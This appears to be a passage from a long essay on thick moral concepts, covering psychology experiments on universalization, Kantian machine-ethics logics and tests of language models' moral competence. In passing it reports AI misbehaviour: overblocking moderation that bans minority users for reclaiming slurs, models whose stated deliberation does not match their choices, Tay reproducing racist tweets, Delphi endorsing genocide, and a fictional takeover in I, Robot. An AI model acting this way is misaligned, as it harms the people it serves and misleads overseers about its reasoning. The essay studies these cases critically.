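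The most recent evidence is about fairness. *Unfairness isn't morally wrong to preschoolers (or adults) in most cases* (DeJong, 2026) reports two studies in which four-year-olds and adults rated the seriousness of physical harm, of somebody getting less than others, and of breaking social rules such as a dress code. The children rated unequal shares about as serious as breaking a dress code. When told that the person with less was sad, they rated the inequality as serious as a moral violation. Adults rated it like a breach of a social rule whether or not sadness was mentioned.

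The four-year-olds may have had the descriptive part of *unfair* but lacked the condemnation until someone supplied it. It could also be that they didn't see what was wrong with unequal shares until the researchers pointed to the sad child. A more mundane explanation is that the children were condemning the sadness and would have done so whatever caused it. DeJong's announcement gives no sample sizes. The studies also measured how children judge unequal shares, and a child may shout "No fair!" for years without meaning what an adult means by it.

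Very young children may reject a rule because of what it would be like if everyone followed it. *Preschoolers agree to and enforce prosocial but not selfish sharing norms* starts from Kant's point about a world without help and tests whether preschoolers would agree to a norm that everyone shares nothing. They did not, though they accepted norms of sharing. A child who likes receiving sweets has a simpler reason to reject the selfish norm, so the children need not have been reasoning as Kant did.

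None of this clearly favours either picture. To decide between them, researchers could teach children an unfamiliar thick word, explain its point to only half of them, and compare how well the two groups apply it to new cases. If the uninformed half did just as well, that would be a serious problem for McDowell's view. Even then, the way children learn a concept need not reveal its structure, since people can learn separate skills together, as they do with steering and braking.

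### The fishing hook

Adults might judge by a formal test, whatever they learned as children. The best evidence that some do is *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020), which studied the question "What if everyone felt free to do that?"

They asked about cases in which an action is harmless if a few people do it and disastrous if many do. Twenty people on holiday are fishing in a lake. A new hook would let each of them catch far more fish. If fewer than three use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook, and he knows from speaking to all the others that none of them will use it.

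The researchers varied how many of the others wanted to use the hook. In one version none of them did, because they had enough fish and liked a leisurely pace. In the other, all nineteen wanted to, but each had decided against it for the sake of the fish. In both versions, John's use of the hook harms nobody and breaks no community rule. Yet 76 per cent of participants found it morally acceptable in the first version and only 44 per cent in the second. Scenarios about mushrooms, birds, rabbits and clams gave similar results.

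Perhaps participants took the others' restraint as a sign that people disapproved of the hook. To check this, Levine and colleagues wrote two more versions in which all the others were interested in the hook but kept to traditional methods out of personal commitment. 51 per cent of participants accepted what John did when too many hooks would have destroyed the fish, compared with 93 per cent when no number of hooks could have harmed them. The others behaved identically in both versions, so their disapproval can't explain the difference.

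The proposed explanation is a short formula. Let *U*(0) be how well things go if nobody uses the hook, and *U*(*n*) how well they go if all *n* people who want to use it do so. The probability that someone judges John's act acceptable is then

P = 1 / (1 + eᵏ), where k = τ × (*U*(0) − *U*(*n*)) + β.

τ is how strongly the difference between the two imagined worlds affects the judgment, and β is a general leaning towards strictness or leniency. The values τ = 2 and β = −1 are invented for illustration. If few people want the hook, so that the two worlds are equally good, then k = −1 and P is about 0.73. If many people want it and the imagined world is worse by 1, then k = 1 and P falls to about 0.27. Someone who considered only the effect of John's own hook on the lake would see no difference between the cases.

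In another version, John runs a tour boat, so his interests are separate from everyone else's. A new motor oil would raise his profits however many people used it, but widespread use would kill the fish that others depend on. When the others were not interested in the oil, 71 per cent of participants found it acceptable for John to use it, but only 42 per cent did when they were. John's plan would still work if everyone copied it, unlike that of Kant's lying borrower. Many participants condemned him anyway, so they seem to have been thinking about everybody's welfare.

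### How many people reason this way?

In a further experiment, each participant judged John six times, with a different number of interested people each time. Fifty-five per cent accepted his action every time and 18 per cent rejected it every time. The other 27 per cent changed their answers, mostly when universal permission would start to harm the lake. These figures exclude half of the original 700 participants, who failed questions about the story.

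Levine and colleagues also tried simpler stories on 191 children aged four to eleven. In one story, Jimmy wants to take a rock from a path for his collection. In one version no other child wants a rock, and in the other they all want one but leave the path intact. Of the 180 children who heard both versions, 143 gave the same answer to both, 26 changed their answer as universalizing predicts, and 11 changed it in the opposite direction. The difference is real but small, and Levine and colleagues warn that they ran fewer checks with children than with adults.

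*When it is not out of line to get out of line* (Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea behind the fishing experiment in a different setting, without telling participants what would happen if everybody joined in. Forty-nine people watched 39 short clips from a simple video game in which eight characters queue for water and one leaves the line. On some maps all eight could walk straight to a wide pond without trouble, while on others they would collide in front of a single well. The researchers simulated what would happen if everyone left the line and compared the results with the viewers' moral ratings.

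Viewers gave higher ratings where things would have worked out well if everyone had left the line. For 64 per cent of viewers, this universalizability helped to predict their judgments even after the researchers allowed for the actual effects on welfare, harm and equality. But those actual effects mattered at least as much. A model with all the factors correlated with the average ratings at 0.89, and without universalizability the correlation was still 0.84. A viewer who never asked "What if everyone did that?" might also judge more leniently on a map with plenty of water and space, because cutting in line seems less serious there.

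Universalizing is one of several methods that treat morality as a kind of agreement. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* describes experiments in which a stranger offers a person a large sum to paint a neighbour's house blue without asking the neighbour. Many participants thought this acceptable if the sum was big enough to compensate the neighbour, as though they had imagined the person and the neighbour making a deal. In a follow-up, roughly a third of participants reasoned this way throughout, a third stuck to the rule about other people's property, and a third switched between the two depending on the stakes.

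Imagined deals can also reproduce real inequalities. In another set of experiments in the review, participants judged who could ask whom to do something unpleasant, such as getting out of a shared taxi second. They tended to side with whoever had more bargaining power, which at the team lunch would be the manager.

### Was John selfish?

The fishing experiment is good evidence that some people apply a formal test, but that test is not quite Hare's. Hare would have John imagine changing places with one of the others, who would then be the only one using the hook. Nobody is harmed in that case either, so John can prescribe it.

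John could even pass the test that Levine and colleagues describe if he stated his principle carefully enough. If everyone felt free to use the hook only when nobody else was going to, the fish would be safe. Participants who condemned him must have had a broader principle in mind, such as "Use the hook if you want to". Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how people choose the principle to universalize. This is the problem of relevant descriptions again, and a thick concept might solve it. John's careful principle sounds like an excuse because it lets him benefit from other people's restraint, which people call "selfish" or "unfair".

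Participants may from the start have thought of John as taking advantage of others. He does so if everyone else on the lake wants the hook and gives it up, but not if nobody else wants it. This could explain the drop from 76 to 44 per cent without assuming that participants imagined a world in which everyone fishes. It also fits the later comparison fairly well, since John depends on the others' restraint only if too many hooks would destroy the fish.

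When Levine and colleagues asked a separate group which explanations of why John was wrong were convincing, 86 per cent accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad", and 56 per cent accepted "that was unfair". Only about a quarter accepted the explanation that he had harmed someone. Participants could choose as many as they liked, so we can't tell from their answers which thought came first. The first two explanations may not compete, because *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) describes universalizing as a way of asking whether someone is claiming a privilege that she could not grant to everyone, and many people would call that a question about fairness.

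The same paper suggests that universalizing is probably slow and deliberate, because it takes a lot of information. If so, people can't do it every time they judge an action. In a test with twelve short stories, participants accepted the "if everyone did that" explanation in 77 per cent of their answers about cases like overfishing. For stories about harm, such as hitting someone, they accepted it in 52 per cent and "because that harmed someone" in 90 per cent. Universalizing wouldn't be much use in judging the manager at lunch either, because the manager humiliates one trainee at a time and each reading is bad enough by itself.

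### Asking only for a thin answer

Both groups of researchers asked whether an action was morally acceptable, which is a thin question. In *Thick Concepts and the Moral Brain* (2011), the sociologist Gabriel Abend argued that psychologists and neuroscientists typically study judgments about what is right, appropriate or permissible, and then propose theories of morality in general. In Joshua Greene's brain-imaging experiments, for example, people in a scanner decided whether it was "appropriate" to push a man off a footbridge to save five others. They were not asked whether pushing him was cruel or violated his dignity.

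A person may answer "not appropriate" because they thought the push was callous, or without any such thought. The recorded answer is the same either way, so experiments of this kind can't show whether people use thick concepts to reach their judgments. Abend's criticism alone gives no reason to think they do.

Abend did not believe that psychologists could fix this just by adding a few thick words to their questionnaires, and he wanted anthropologists, historians and sociologists to take part in the research. He thought that concepts such as *exploitation* and *fanaticism* depend on a society's history and institutions, and that this counts against the idea of a moral capacity built into every human brain. *Chaste* does seem to depend on a society in this way, but it is less clear that *cruel* does. Even if all thick concepts did, the universal capacity might be a capacity to learn whichever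 ones a society uses.

Psychologists have become more careful about what they mean by a moral judgment, but this does not necessarily answer the objection. Malle (2020) distinguishes evaluations, judgments about norms, judgments of wrongness and judgments of blame. An evaluation can be thick or thin, so sorting experiments under these headings need not reveal whether any of them used a thick word.

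A written scenario also gives readers much of the information they would otherwise have to notice for themselves. Levine and colleagues told participants how many people wanted the hook and how many hooks the lake could stand. A scenario about the team lunch would either mention the trainee's nerves or leave them out, and participants would not have to spot them either way. Kwon and colleagues' clips are better in this respect because viewers had to see for themselves who was in whose way.

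Some researchers have since studied thick terms directly. The experiments on taking back a verdict show how people understand a thick word when somebody else uses it. Pascale Willemsen and Judith Martens came closer to showing what people judge by, since their participants treated "it would be cruel" as a strong point against an option. But the experimenters supplied the word and did not test whether people who think about cruelty unprompted reach different verdicts from people who don't.

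Researchers could test this by filming the lunch and showing it to three groups. All the viewers would judge whether the reading was acceptable, but one group would first say whether it was cruel, and another whether it was painful for anyone. If only the question about cruelty changed the verdicts, the concept of cruelty would be contributing something that a descriptive concept does not. If both questions had the same effect, it would seem that people had only needed a reminder to watch the trainee's face.

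## What would an artificial agent need in order to judge morally?

Suppose an engineer wants to build an office assistant that would have advised the manager to keep the list in her pocket. The engineer could have it check every proposed action against a formal test like Kant's or Hare's, or try to give it a grasp of concepts such as *cruel* and *honest*. People in machine ethics, the field that tries to build machines capable of moral reasoning, have proposed both approaches and run into many of the same difficulties as Hare and his critics.

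### Programming the universal law

Kant's test appealed to machine ethicists early because it looks like something a computer could carry out. In *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), Thomas Powers suggested that a program could classify actions as forbidden, permissible or obligatory by checking each maxim for consistency. He also warned that such a test may be vacuous, because it might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. It might therefore fail to forbid the manager's maxim of reading out newcomers' mistakes for a laugh, which has no obvious contradiction. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006), Powers considered three ways the machine might reason: deducing actions directly from facts, using commonsense rules that allow exceptions, or looking for coherence, much as people do when they revise their beliefs.

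Later programs use a more demanding idea of contradiction, which the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard championed. A maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone with that purpose acted the same way. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, turns this into a logic. In his main example, Karli plans to borrow money from Jan for a trip by falsely promising to repay it. The logic replaces the names with variables, which gives a universal law:

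∀x (x wills that x has travel money → ∃y (x makes a false promise to y))

Under this law, everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody. The next step is to suppose that Karli wills both this law and her own maxim, and to look for a contradiction. Olson supplies three facts for this purpose.

1. Somebody besides Karli wants travel money.
2. A promise to repay brings in money only if the other person believes it.
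3. People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

Under the universal law somebody makes a false promise, so nobody believes promises, and Karli's promise cannot get her the money. But she assumes that it will when she acts on her maxim. She wills a contradiction, so the maxim is impermissible.

The third fact is too strong. Taken literally, it means that one false promise anywhere destroys all trust, so Karli's own lie would defeat its purpose, and the contradiction would appear before anyone universalized anything. Olson recognizes that promising survives the occasional lie and plans to add quantifiers such as "most" and "few".

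Olson's logic has one clear advantage over a program with a fixed rule against harm. Such a program would forbid a surgeon to cut into a willing patient unless someone had added an exception. Olson's logic permits the operation because cutting would still save lives if every surgeon did it.

The manager's maxim would probably pass too. If everyone who wanted a laugh read out a newcomer's mistakes, most of them would still get one. Newcomers might learn to hide their mistakes, leaving managers with nothing to read out, but then the maxim would fail because the jokes had run out, which has nothing to do with the trainee. Describing the act as humiliating her would not change the result, since reading out mistakes would humiliate people as well as before. Under Olson's logic, a maxim can also fail if its universal law would deprive the agent of something she needs in order to will anything at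 all, such as being alive. This is how the logic rules out never helping anyone. But people survive being humiliated at lunch, so this test would not rule out the manager's maxim either.

### Who describes the act?

In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) automated a similar test using Isabelle, a program that constructs and checks logical proofs. She defined a lie as a false statement whose purpose requires somebody to believe it, and a joke as a false statement whose purpose does not. She also assumed that people stop believing a statement if everyone makes it falsely. With these premises, the program proved that lies are wrong and jokes are permissible. The assumptions are sensible, but the definitions already contain most of the answer. Somebody has to decide whether a remark was a lie or a joke before the proof can begin.

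Unlike Olson, Singh includes circumstances in her maxims, which lets people tailor a maxim to suit themselves. For example, a man called John Doe can restrict his maxim of lying for money to people with his name, and it will pass the test although it should fail. Singh acknowledges that her system cannot tell which circumstances are morally relevant, and that this takes knowledge of the social context. Olson leaves circumstances out for this reason, but he has the same trouble with actions. He admits that the logic may permit a murder if somebody describes it as destroying a collection of cells. This is the problem of relevant descriptions again. It is easy to overlook when people apply the test, because they bring so much understanding to it, whereas these systems have only the descriptions that somebody has typed in.

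Machine learning might supply the descriptions. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) propose that a program derive a "test proposition" from a formal principle and a planned action. The action is ethical only if the proposition is true, and a learning system helps to judge whether it is. They don't want the learning system to supply any of the principles, because a machine that learns values from people also learns their faults. One of their examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and soon answered racist and misogynistic tweets with similar ones.

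The division works well if the test proposition is a plain factual claim, such as that people would still believe promises. But if one of the principles forbids cruelty, the test proposition is "The reading would not be cruel". A system that can judge this has learned more than facts, unless *cruel* has the value-free test that Hare wanted. So the proposal depends on Hare's view of separability, unless it does without words like "cruel".

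Sanwoolu (2025) relies more heavily on machine learning. She accepts that AI systems are not moral agents in Kant's sense, since they lack free will and do not give themselves laws, but she thinks designers can still align them with his test. Transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, could pick out the morally salient facts for a maxim, as practical judgement does in people. This seems the most realistic of these proposals. It also resembles Barbara Herman's repair of Kant's test, except that a language model takes the place of upbringing. If the model leaves the trainee's nerves out of the maxim, no later step will add them, so most of the possible moral errors would occur before the formal test begins.

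### Strict, loose or learned

Any principle, such as "Be honest", contains words that somebody has to interpret. Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that this leaves designers with three bad options.

They can fix the meaning strictly, perhaps as never saying what one believes to be false. The machine will then apply the rule mechanically, even when a murderer asks where his victim is. Or they can leave the machine some freedom to interpret the word. But people disagree about what moral words require, and the machine may find a loophole that nobody expected. Arvan illustrates this with the film *I, Robot*, in which a computer that must not let humans come to harm decides to enslave humanity for its own good. Finally, the machine can learn the meaning from how people behave. People lie, so it will probably lie too, and its greater abilities may let it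 do more damage.

Arvan thinks that humans escape this trilemma through "mental time-travel". They imagine different possible pasts and futures, and they settle how to apply a moral principle by negotiating and renegotiating with each other. He argues that machines with more processing power could do the same more reliably and would make better choices than we do by our own standards.

People plausibly settle what honesty requires by negotiating. A manager and a trainee might agree that the trainee wants to hear everything about a bad presentation, but not ten minutes before she gives it. However, the office staff may have negotiated what it takes to be a *good sport* before the trainee arrived. A machine that joined such negotiations would need some way to notice who was missing or had little bargaining power.

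The third option may also be better than Arvan suggests. People lie, but they also complain about lies, apologize for them and stop trusting liars. A machine that learned from all of this could learn that people lie and also that there is a standard against lying, as children presumably do.

### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) aim to align both AI systems and the institutions around them, such as companies and markets, with what people value. An AI system may do exactly what its operator intends and still cause harm, if the operator profits from keeping people scrolling through their phones. They want designers to represent much more of what people care about, using "thick models of value". These are structured representations of values and norms that separate lasting values from passing wants, make room for shared norms, and record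 enough of the reasons behind a value to apply it in new situations. They defend this proposal by criticizing two alternatives.

The first is to represent what people want as a ranking of outcomes, or as numbers for how strongly they want them, as Hare's calculation about the lunch did. Rankings mix values with everything else that affects choice. If a man puts his career before his relationships, the ranking looks the same whether he is ambitious or under pressure from his family. Some economists try to fix this by leaving out choices that people make under the influence of addiction, and others by asking what people would choose with full information. But as Edelman and colleagues point out, someone then has to decide what counts as full information or a distorting influence, and cannot do so from the ranking. Even finding out whether a woman values integrity requires knowing which questions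 to ask her, for example about telling the truth when it is unkind.

Rankings also leave out reasons. A person may value honesty because it makes trust possible, but her ranking shows only that she puts honesty above something else. Two groups that disagree about free speech can each give arguments that the other can answer, but their rankings make the disagreement look like a difference in taste. Rankings likewise show the change from accepting slavery to rejecting it as merely a change in preference.

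A utilitarian might reply that reasons matter only because they help us find out what people would want if they knew more. This reply would save the ranking as a theory of what is right, but it would help the engineer less, who has to learn the ranking from what people actually do.

The second alternative is to write values down in ordinary language and let a language model interpret them. Edelman and colleagues' examples include OpenAI's Model Spec, a document about how the company's models should behave, and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with written principles. They object that free text does not commit anyone to a view of what values are or how they are structured, so a political slogan can be included as easily as a value. Vague principles also need constant revision as they fail in new cases. One failure they list is AI moderation that bans members of minorities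 for reclaiming slurs.

A thick model is supposed to restrict what can count as a value, much as grammar restricts what can count as a sentence, without telling people which values to hold. Edelman and colleagues mention one approach that represents values as "attentional policies", which presumably describe what a person looks out for when she chooses. A policy for kindness might include checking who at the table is not laughing. This fits the claim that people need thick concepts to notice what there is to judge. Edelman and colleagues admit that such work is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

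Edelman and colleagues refer to the philosophical distinction between thick and thin concepts, but they use "thick" somewhat differently from Bernard Williams. Williams called a *concept* thick if its application depends on what the world is like and often gives people a reason to act. Edelman and colleagues call a *representation* thick if it contains information about a value's justification and social meaning and rests on some account of what values are. *Cruel* is a standard thick concept, but the bare line of text "Don't be cruel" would be thin in their sense. A thick model could also represent someone's wish to do the right thing, along with her reasons, even though *right* is a thin concept.

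So the case for thick models does not depend on whether *cruel* divides into a description and a verdict. A structured representation can also contain bad values. The manager could give reasons for admiring a good sport, explain how this holds the team together, and say how it applies to next month's newcomer. Edelman and colleagues hope to distinguish changes in values that people would endorse on reflection from those due to pressure or manipulation. That distinction would help if the trainee came to value being a good sport only because everyone laughed at her. It would help less with colleagues who had reflected at length and still thought the readings were good for people.

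### Telling a model to be honest

Suppose the manager asks an AI system to write the trainee's first review, and it lists only her mistakes. Every item is true, as it was at the lunch. Developers who want an honest system could try to prevent this with a rule, with a definition, or by relying on the ordinary meaning of "honest".

A rule against false statements permits a one-sided review if every sentence in it is true. A definition of honesty that also rules out giving readers a false impression seems to forbid the review, but every summary omits something, so the system must still judge which omissions mislead. If the developers simply write "Be honest", the system must make that judgement with whatever grasp of the word it has acquired. It may then handle cases that no rule or definition covers, but the developers will find it harder to predict what it does and to show that it went wrong.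 Checking whether a review is one-sided takes some of the same judgement that the system needed to write it, whereas anyone with the facts can check whether a sentence is false.

These methods can work together. A developer might forbid outright lies with a strict rule and leave omissions to be judged by the ordinary meaning of *honest*. That would suit a concept like this one, which has a fairly clear descriptive core and disputed edges. It would suit *cruel* less well, because it is hard to think of a strict rule that covers even the central cases.

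A written document can also answer part of Edelman and colleagues' objection. The word "honest" alone gives no reason why honesty matters, but an author can add that people need to be able to rely on what the system tells them. A reader could then use that purpose to interpret the word in a new case, as Kovesi and Dworkin recommended. With enough reasons and examples, ordinary text starts to resemble a thick model of value. The remaining difference is that a thick model would fix in advance how the reasons and values fit together, which a text leaves to its interpreter.

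### Can a model fill the gaps?

No document can list every case, so a model has to extend what it has learned to new ones. Matthieu Queloz questioned in 2025 whether a model can do this for values as it does for facts. Truths about the physical world are mostly coherent, which helps a model correct mistakes and fill gaps. For example, if it has learned that a town has no railway and that somebody arrived there by train last week, it can work out that something is wrong. Values may not form a coherent system, and if they don't, a model cannot rely on coherence to work out what they require.

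A model may know a great deal about honesty and kindness and still be unable to infer what the dying author's friend should say about the bad last book. If Dworkin was right that all true values support each other, there is an answer. Edelman and colleagues mention that many philosophers suspect something similar, and that integrity, for example, seems to require both honesty and courage. But values can support each other in some cases and conflict in others, so examples like integrity do not refute Queloz.

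One could reply that people make moral judgments without a complete system. Susan Hurley's method needs only a few clear cases in which the same reasons conflict, and a hypothesis that explains them. A model could use that method too, but it would have to recognize when the clear cases support more than one hypothesis and report this instead of giving a confident answer. Queloz concludes that the less systematic values are, the less people can leave their practical deliberation to a machine. Hurley's method does not remove that worry, because when the clear cases don't settle a question, somebody still has to decide and take responsibility for the decision.

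### Adam's father

Robert Sparrow thinks that no machine could take over that decision, even if it gave excellent answers. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he imagines that Adam's father is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, follows its advice, and sleeps well.

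Most readers will feel that something has gone wrong. Nobody would feel this about a man who used an app to work out his mortgage payments or followed a mechanic's advice about his car. Sparrow, drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, explains the difference by saying that a moral problem belongs to a particular person. Adam can ask for advice, but any remorse he feels will be about his own decision. This resembles Peter Winch's view of Captain Vere, although Sparrow does not claim that two people in Adam's position could decide differently and be equally right.

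Sparrow also holds that the source of moral advice matters. A sentence that would be banal on a tea towel may carry weight when it comes from someone who has faced a similar choice. Its weight comes partly from the life the speaker has lived and partly from the seriousness we can see in her face and hear in her voice. In Sparrow's view, machines lack both. He argues that we cannot make sense of the idea of a machine whose life has been ruined by remorse, and that "wise" and "foolish" do not apply to machines because we could not tell a wise one from a foolish one. He concludes that machines can offer at best a shallow imitation of ethics.

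Part of this argument seems to be about Adam more than the app. If he had handed the decision to a wise aunt and slept just as well, he would have been shallow in the same way. So the example shows that we must make some decisions ourselves, but it leaves open whether a machine could judge them correctly.

The claim about wisdom is harder to accept. Singh mentions that early versions of Delphi, a system trained on people's moral judgements, produced the judgement that one should commit genocide if it makes everyone happy. Another system might respond that the question leaves out the victims. Sparrow could say that the first system is unreliable rather than foolish, but people who want advice have reason to prefer the second, whether or not they call it wise. We also learn from books by people whose faces we have never seen and whose lives we don't know. Sparrow allows that machines could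 advise us as books do, by explaining a moral theory or helping to frame a problem, which can be very useful.

Powers had already written that achieving only a simulacrum of moral deliberation would not count against a machine, since many humans may do no better. Sparrow would presumably answer that humans who deliberate badly can still come to feel remorse for what they did. That capacity matters a great deal in deciding whom to blame, and Sparrow argues that responsibility for what machines do stays with the people who design or use them. It matters less if the manager only wants to know whether she has overlooked something. An assistant might tell her that the trainee has looked anxious all morning and cannot answer back. She can check the first point by looking across the table and the second by considering who decides whether the trainee keeps her job.

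## What do tests of language models show about their grasp of thick concepts?

Suppose the manager describes her plan to a language model, and the model replies that reading out the list would be cruel. Most people would agree, but this one answer doesn't show whether the model applies the word "cruel" to the same things people do. It also doesn't show whether the model responds to the right details. The model should still call the reading cruel if she describes it as a welcome tradition, but its answer should change if the trainee wrote the list herself. Even after calling the reading cruel, the model may schedule it if it also runs the office calendar.

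A test may measure whether a model applies a thick word as people do, whether it recognizes what makes the word apply, or whether it acts accordingly. People can also do some of these things without the others. Someone who has memorized everything that others call cruel will apply the word correctly until a new kind of case comes up, and many people recognize that an act is cruel and do it anyway.

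### Agreeing with people

The virtue part of ETHICS, a collection of moral questions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, is an early test of how models apply thick words. Each item pairs a short scene with a word for a character trait, and the model has to classify whether the scene shows that trait. If a man holds the lift for a stranger running towards it, "polite" fits and "rude" does not. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) concludes from early results on ETHICS as a whole that models could reproduce accepted norms but fell short of robust ethical understanding.

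Even small models now do fairly well on some of the ETHICS collection. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) tested 14 open models on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, half labelled acceptable (training an enormous dog to shake hands) and half unacceptable (smothering a crying baby). Given one scenario of each kind, a typical model rated the acceptable one higher about nine times in ten. But judging a scenario acceptable or unacceptable is a thin verdict. ETHICS has also been public for years, so a model that got every trait word right today might have been trained on the answers.

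Other evidence of agreement is fairly strong. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) finds that models match people's judgments better when people find the scenarios clear. Models can also predict which scenarios will confuse people and, fairly well, how much people's answers will vary. Predicting that variation would be useful with a word like "fair", whose borderline cases people dispute. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that a leading model will almost certainly give a more sensible answer to a personal dilemma than most humans would.

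In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral evaluation of language models and found that they mainly check whether models match human judgments on carefully prepared scenarios. Hendy, Yanik Guyot and colleagues also object that researchers rely too much on prepackaged scenarios. Such scenarios already pick out what matters, so neither models nor human participants have to notice it themselves. A word like "humiliated" in the description also gives the model most of the verdict.

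### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini et al., 2026), published in *Nature*, explains why agreement may not be enough. UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of co-author Joshua May's university, describes the paper's central distinction as one between moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, and moral competence, which is giving those answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

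A model may do well on a test without grasping the concept, because it may have read the question, or one much like it, along with people's comments, and imitate those comments. Testers therefore need questions that no model has seen. One proposed case involves artificial insemination within a family, and Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* reports that it resembles incest only on the surface. A model that has learned only which words go with condemnation will probably condemn this too. For most people *incest* is a thick concept, so the case comes close to testing whether a model has learned why people object to incest or only what descriptions of it look like.

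Another reason is that moral judgments depend on many things. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues want testers to vary both relevant and irrelevant details and check that a model's answers change only with the relevant ones. This would measure tracking directly. In the lunch example, a tester could change an irrelevant detail by moving the reading from Monday to Tuesday, and then a relevant one by having the trainee write the list and beg the manager to read it.

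Testers have to decide beforehand which details are relevant, and this is harder for some concepts than for others. Hardly anyone will argue about whether it matters that something happens on a Tuesday, but people may disagree about whether the reading is fairer if the manager reads out her own mistakes afterwards. Testers with different views of fairness would then mark the same answer differently. The paper calls a problem of this kind pluralism and suggests that evaluations may have to be specific to cultures. Even that isn't enough for an objectionable concept, because a model might follow a village's use of "chaste" exactly while adding that nobody should think about people in those terms, and the testers would have to decide whether this counts as success.

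May does not believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. The Cosmos Institute essay argues for less scepticism on the grounds that models already handle delicate questions for millions of users. Few of these questions can be ones the model has read before, since nobody has written about each user's particular sister or landlord. This counts against the idea that models only repeat memorized answers. But hardly anyone checks the answers, and a question about a new landlord can closely resemble many old ones.

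### Changing the wording

Tests clearly show that changes which should make no difference to a model's answers sometimes do. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers shifted when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that earlier claims about the moral judgments of language models do not hold up. Newer models may be more consistent than the ones they tested, but anyone who claims this should provide evidence.

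Nokhiz and colleagues report contradiction rates of up to 78 per cent, but their evidence on self-consistency is weaker than that figure makes it seem. They gave three fairly small open models four scenarios, each in three framings for each of three ethical theories. They then translated the answers into logical formulas and looked for contradictions between answers to the same scenario under the same theory.

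That figure comes from a single scenario under a single theory, where 7 of 9 pairs of answers conflicted. Across all the tables, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18 per cent. In the scenario with the high figure, a woman with dementia wakes up terrified every morning and asks for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child says that he is at the shop. In one framing, this lie violates a duty to tell the truth, and the question is whether the lie is morally correct. In another, telling her the truth would put a rule before the duty to protect her, and the question is whether telling the truth is correct, which is a different act. One model answered that it depends on motives and consequences, and then that it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect her. The study counts these answers as a conflict, but a thoughtful person might give both in one conversation.

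The framings based on virtue ethics use thick words most freely. In one scenario, an employee who has repeatedly broken the rules is sorry and has had a hard time. One framing presents leniency towards him as mercy, and another presents dismissing him as steadfastness and integrity. Under virtue ethics, 3 of the 36 pairs of answers conflicted, compared with 9 under deontology, the theory that judges acts by rules and duties. These numbers are too small to show that thick words keep models consistent. It may simply be easier to avoid contradiction when both mercy and integrity are obviously good.

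### What models say about their concepts

In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) asked eight leading models to organize 15 ethical concepts along three independent dimensions. No two models produced the same scheme. GPT-5 proposed self versus other, intent versus outcome, and norm versus consequence. Mistral's model proposed good versus evil, right versus wrong, and fairness versus harm. One of Claude's dimensions was the degree of obligation, which separates admirable acts from required ones.

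Most of the schemes had some form of good and bad as one dimension and something more specific as another. This gives separabilists little support, because the instruction asked for independent dimensions and so practically required the models to separate the two. The task also measures none of the abilities that matter most here. Most people would be bad at arranging "cruel" on a chart with "fair" and "loyal", even if they use the word faultlessly, and a model that draws a good chart may still apply the words badly.

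A model's description of a decision can also differ from the decision it makes. According to Harvard's Ash Center, models that described certain tragic trade-offs as difficult made nearly the same choice every time, whereas people who are truly undecided choose roughly at random. The researchers call this "shedding crocodile tears". The comparison is suggestive but not decisive, since a person can find a choice agonizing and still make the same choice every time. Picking an option in a questionnaire is also still far from acting. Testing whether a model acts on the concept of cruelty would require a task in which the cruel option is convenient and nobody mentions cruelty.

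### Ten attention heads

Liga and colleagues examined the internal workings of language models. When a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong", the parts of the model that influence its answer might respond to moral content, to judging conduct by any standard, moral or not, or merely to the word "morally".

To tell these apart, they wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by a word or so. In one moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. Other pairs involve prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip), manners (greeting or avoiding one's host), taste or evidence. Descriptive pairs don't involve anyone's conduct, such as a harvest after steady rain or after severe drought. Five people rated the pairs without knowing what each was for, and the researchers kept the 227 on which the raters sufficiently agreed: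 80 moral, 107 about other norms and 40 descriptive. They tested models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters on every pair, both with and without "morally" at the end.

A model's verdict on a phrase was the probability it gave to 14 positive words, such as "right" and "good", minus the probability it gave to 14 negative ones. Its preference was the difference between its verdicts on the two versions in a pair.

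The researchers had already identified ten attention heads (the components that bring in information from earlier words) in each model that seemed specific to moral judgment. To find them, they copied each head's output from the better version of a phrase into the worse one and measured how far the verdict moved on moral pairs and on neutral ones. On the new pairs, the heads were not specific to moral judgment. They carried the same share of the total effect for moral pairs as for other norms when the prompt contained "morally" (a ratio of 1.00), and a slightly smaller share for moral pairs when it did not (0.90).

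They carried about a fifth more for norms than for phrases about things. But without the word "morally", they carried just as much for phrases about good and bad luck, such as winning or losing a raffle. They seem to help judge what is good or bad, especially for people, whether or not anyone has behaved well.

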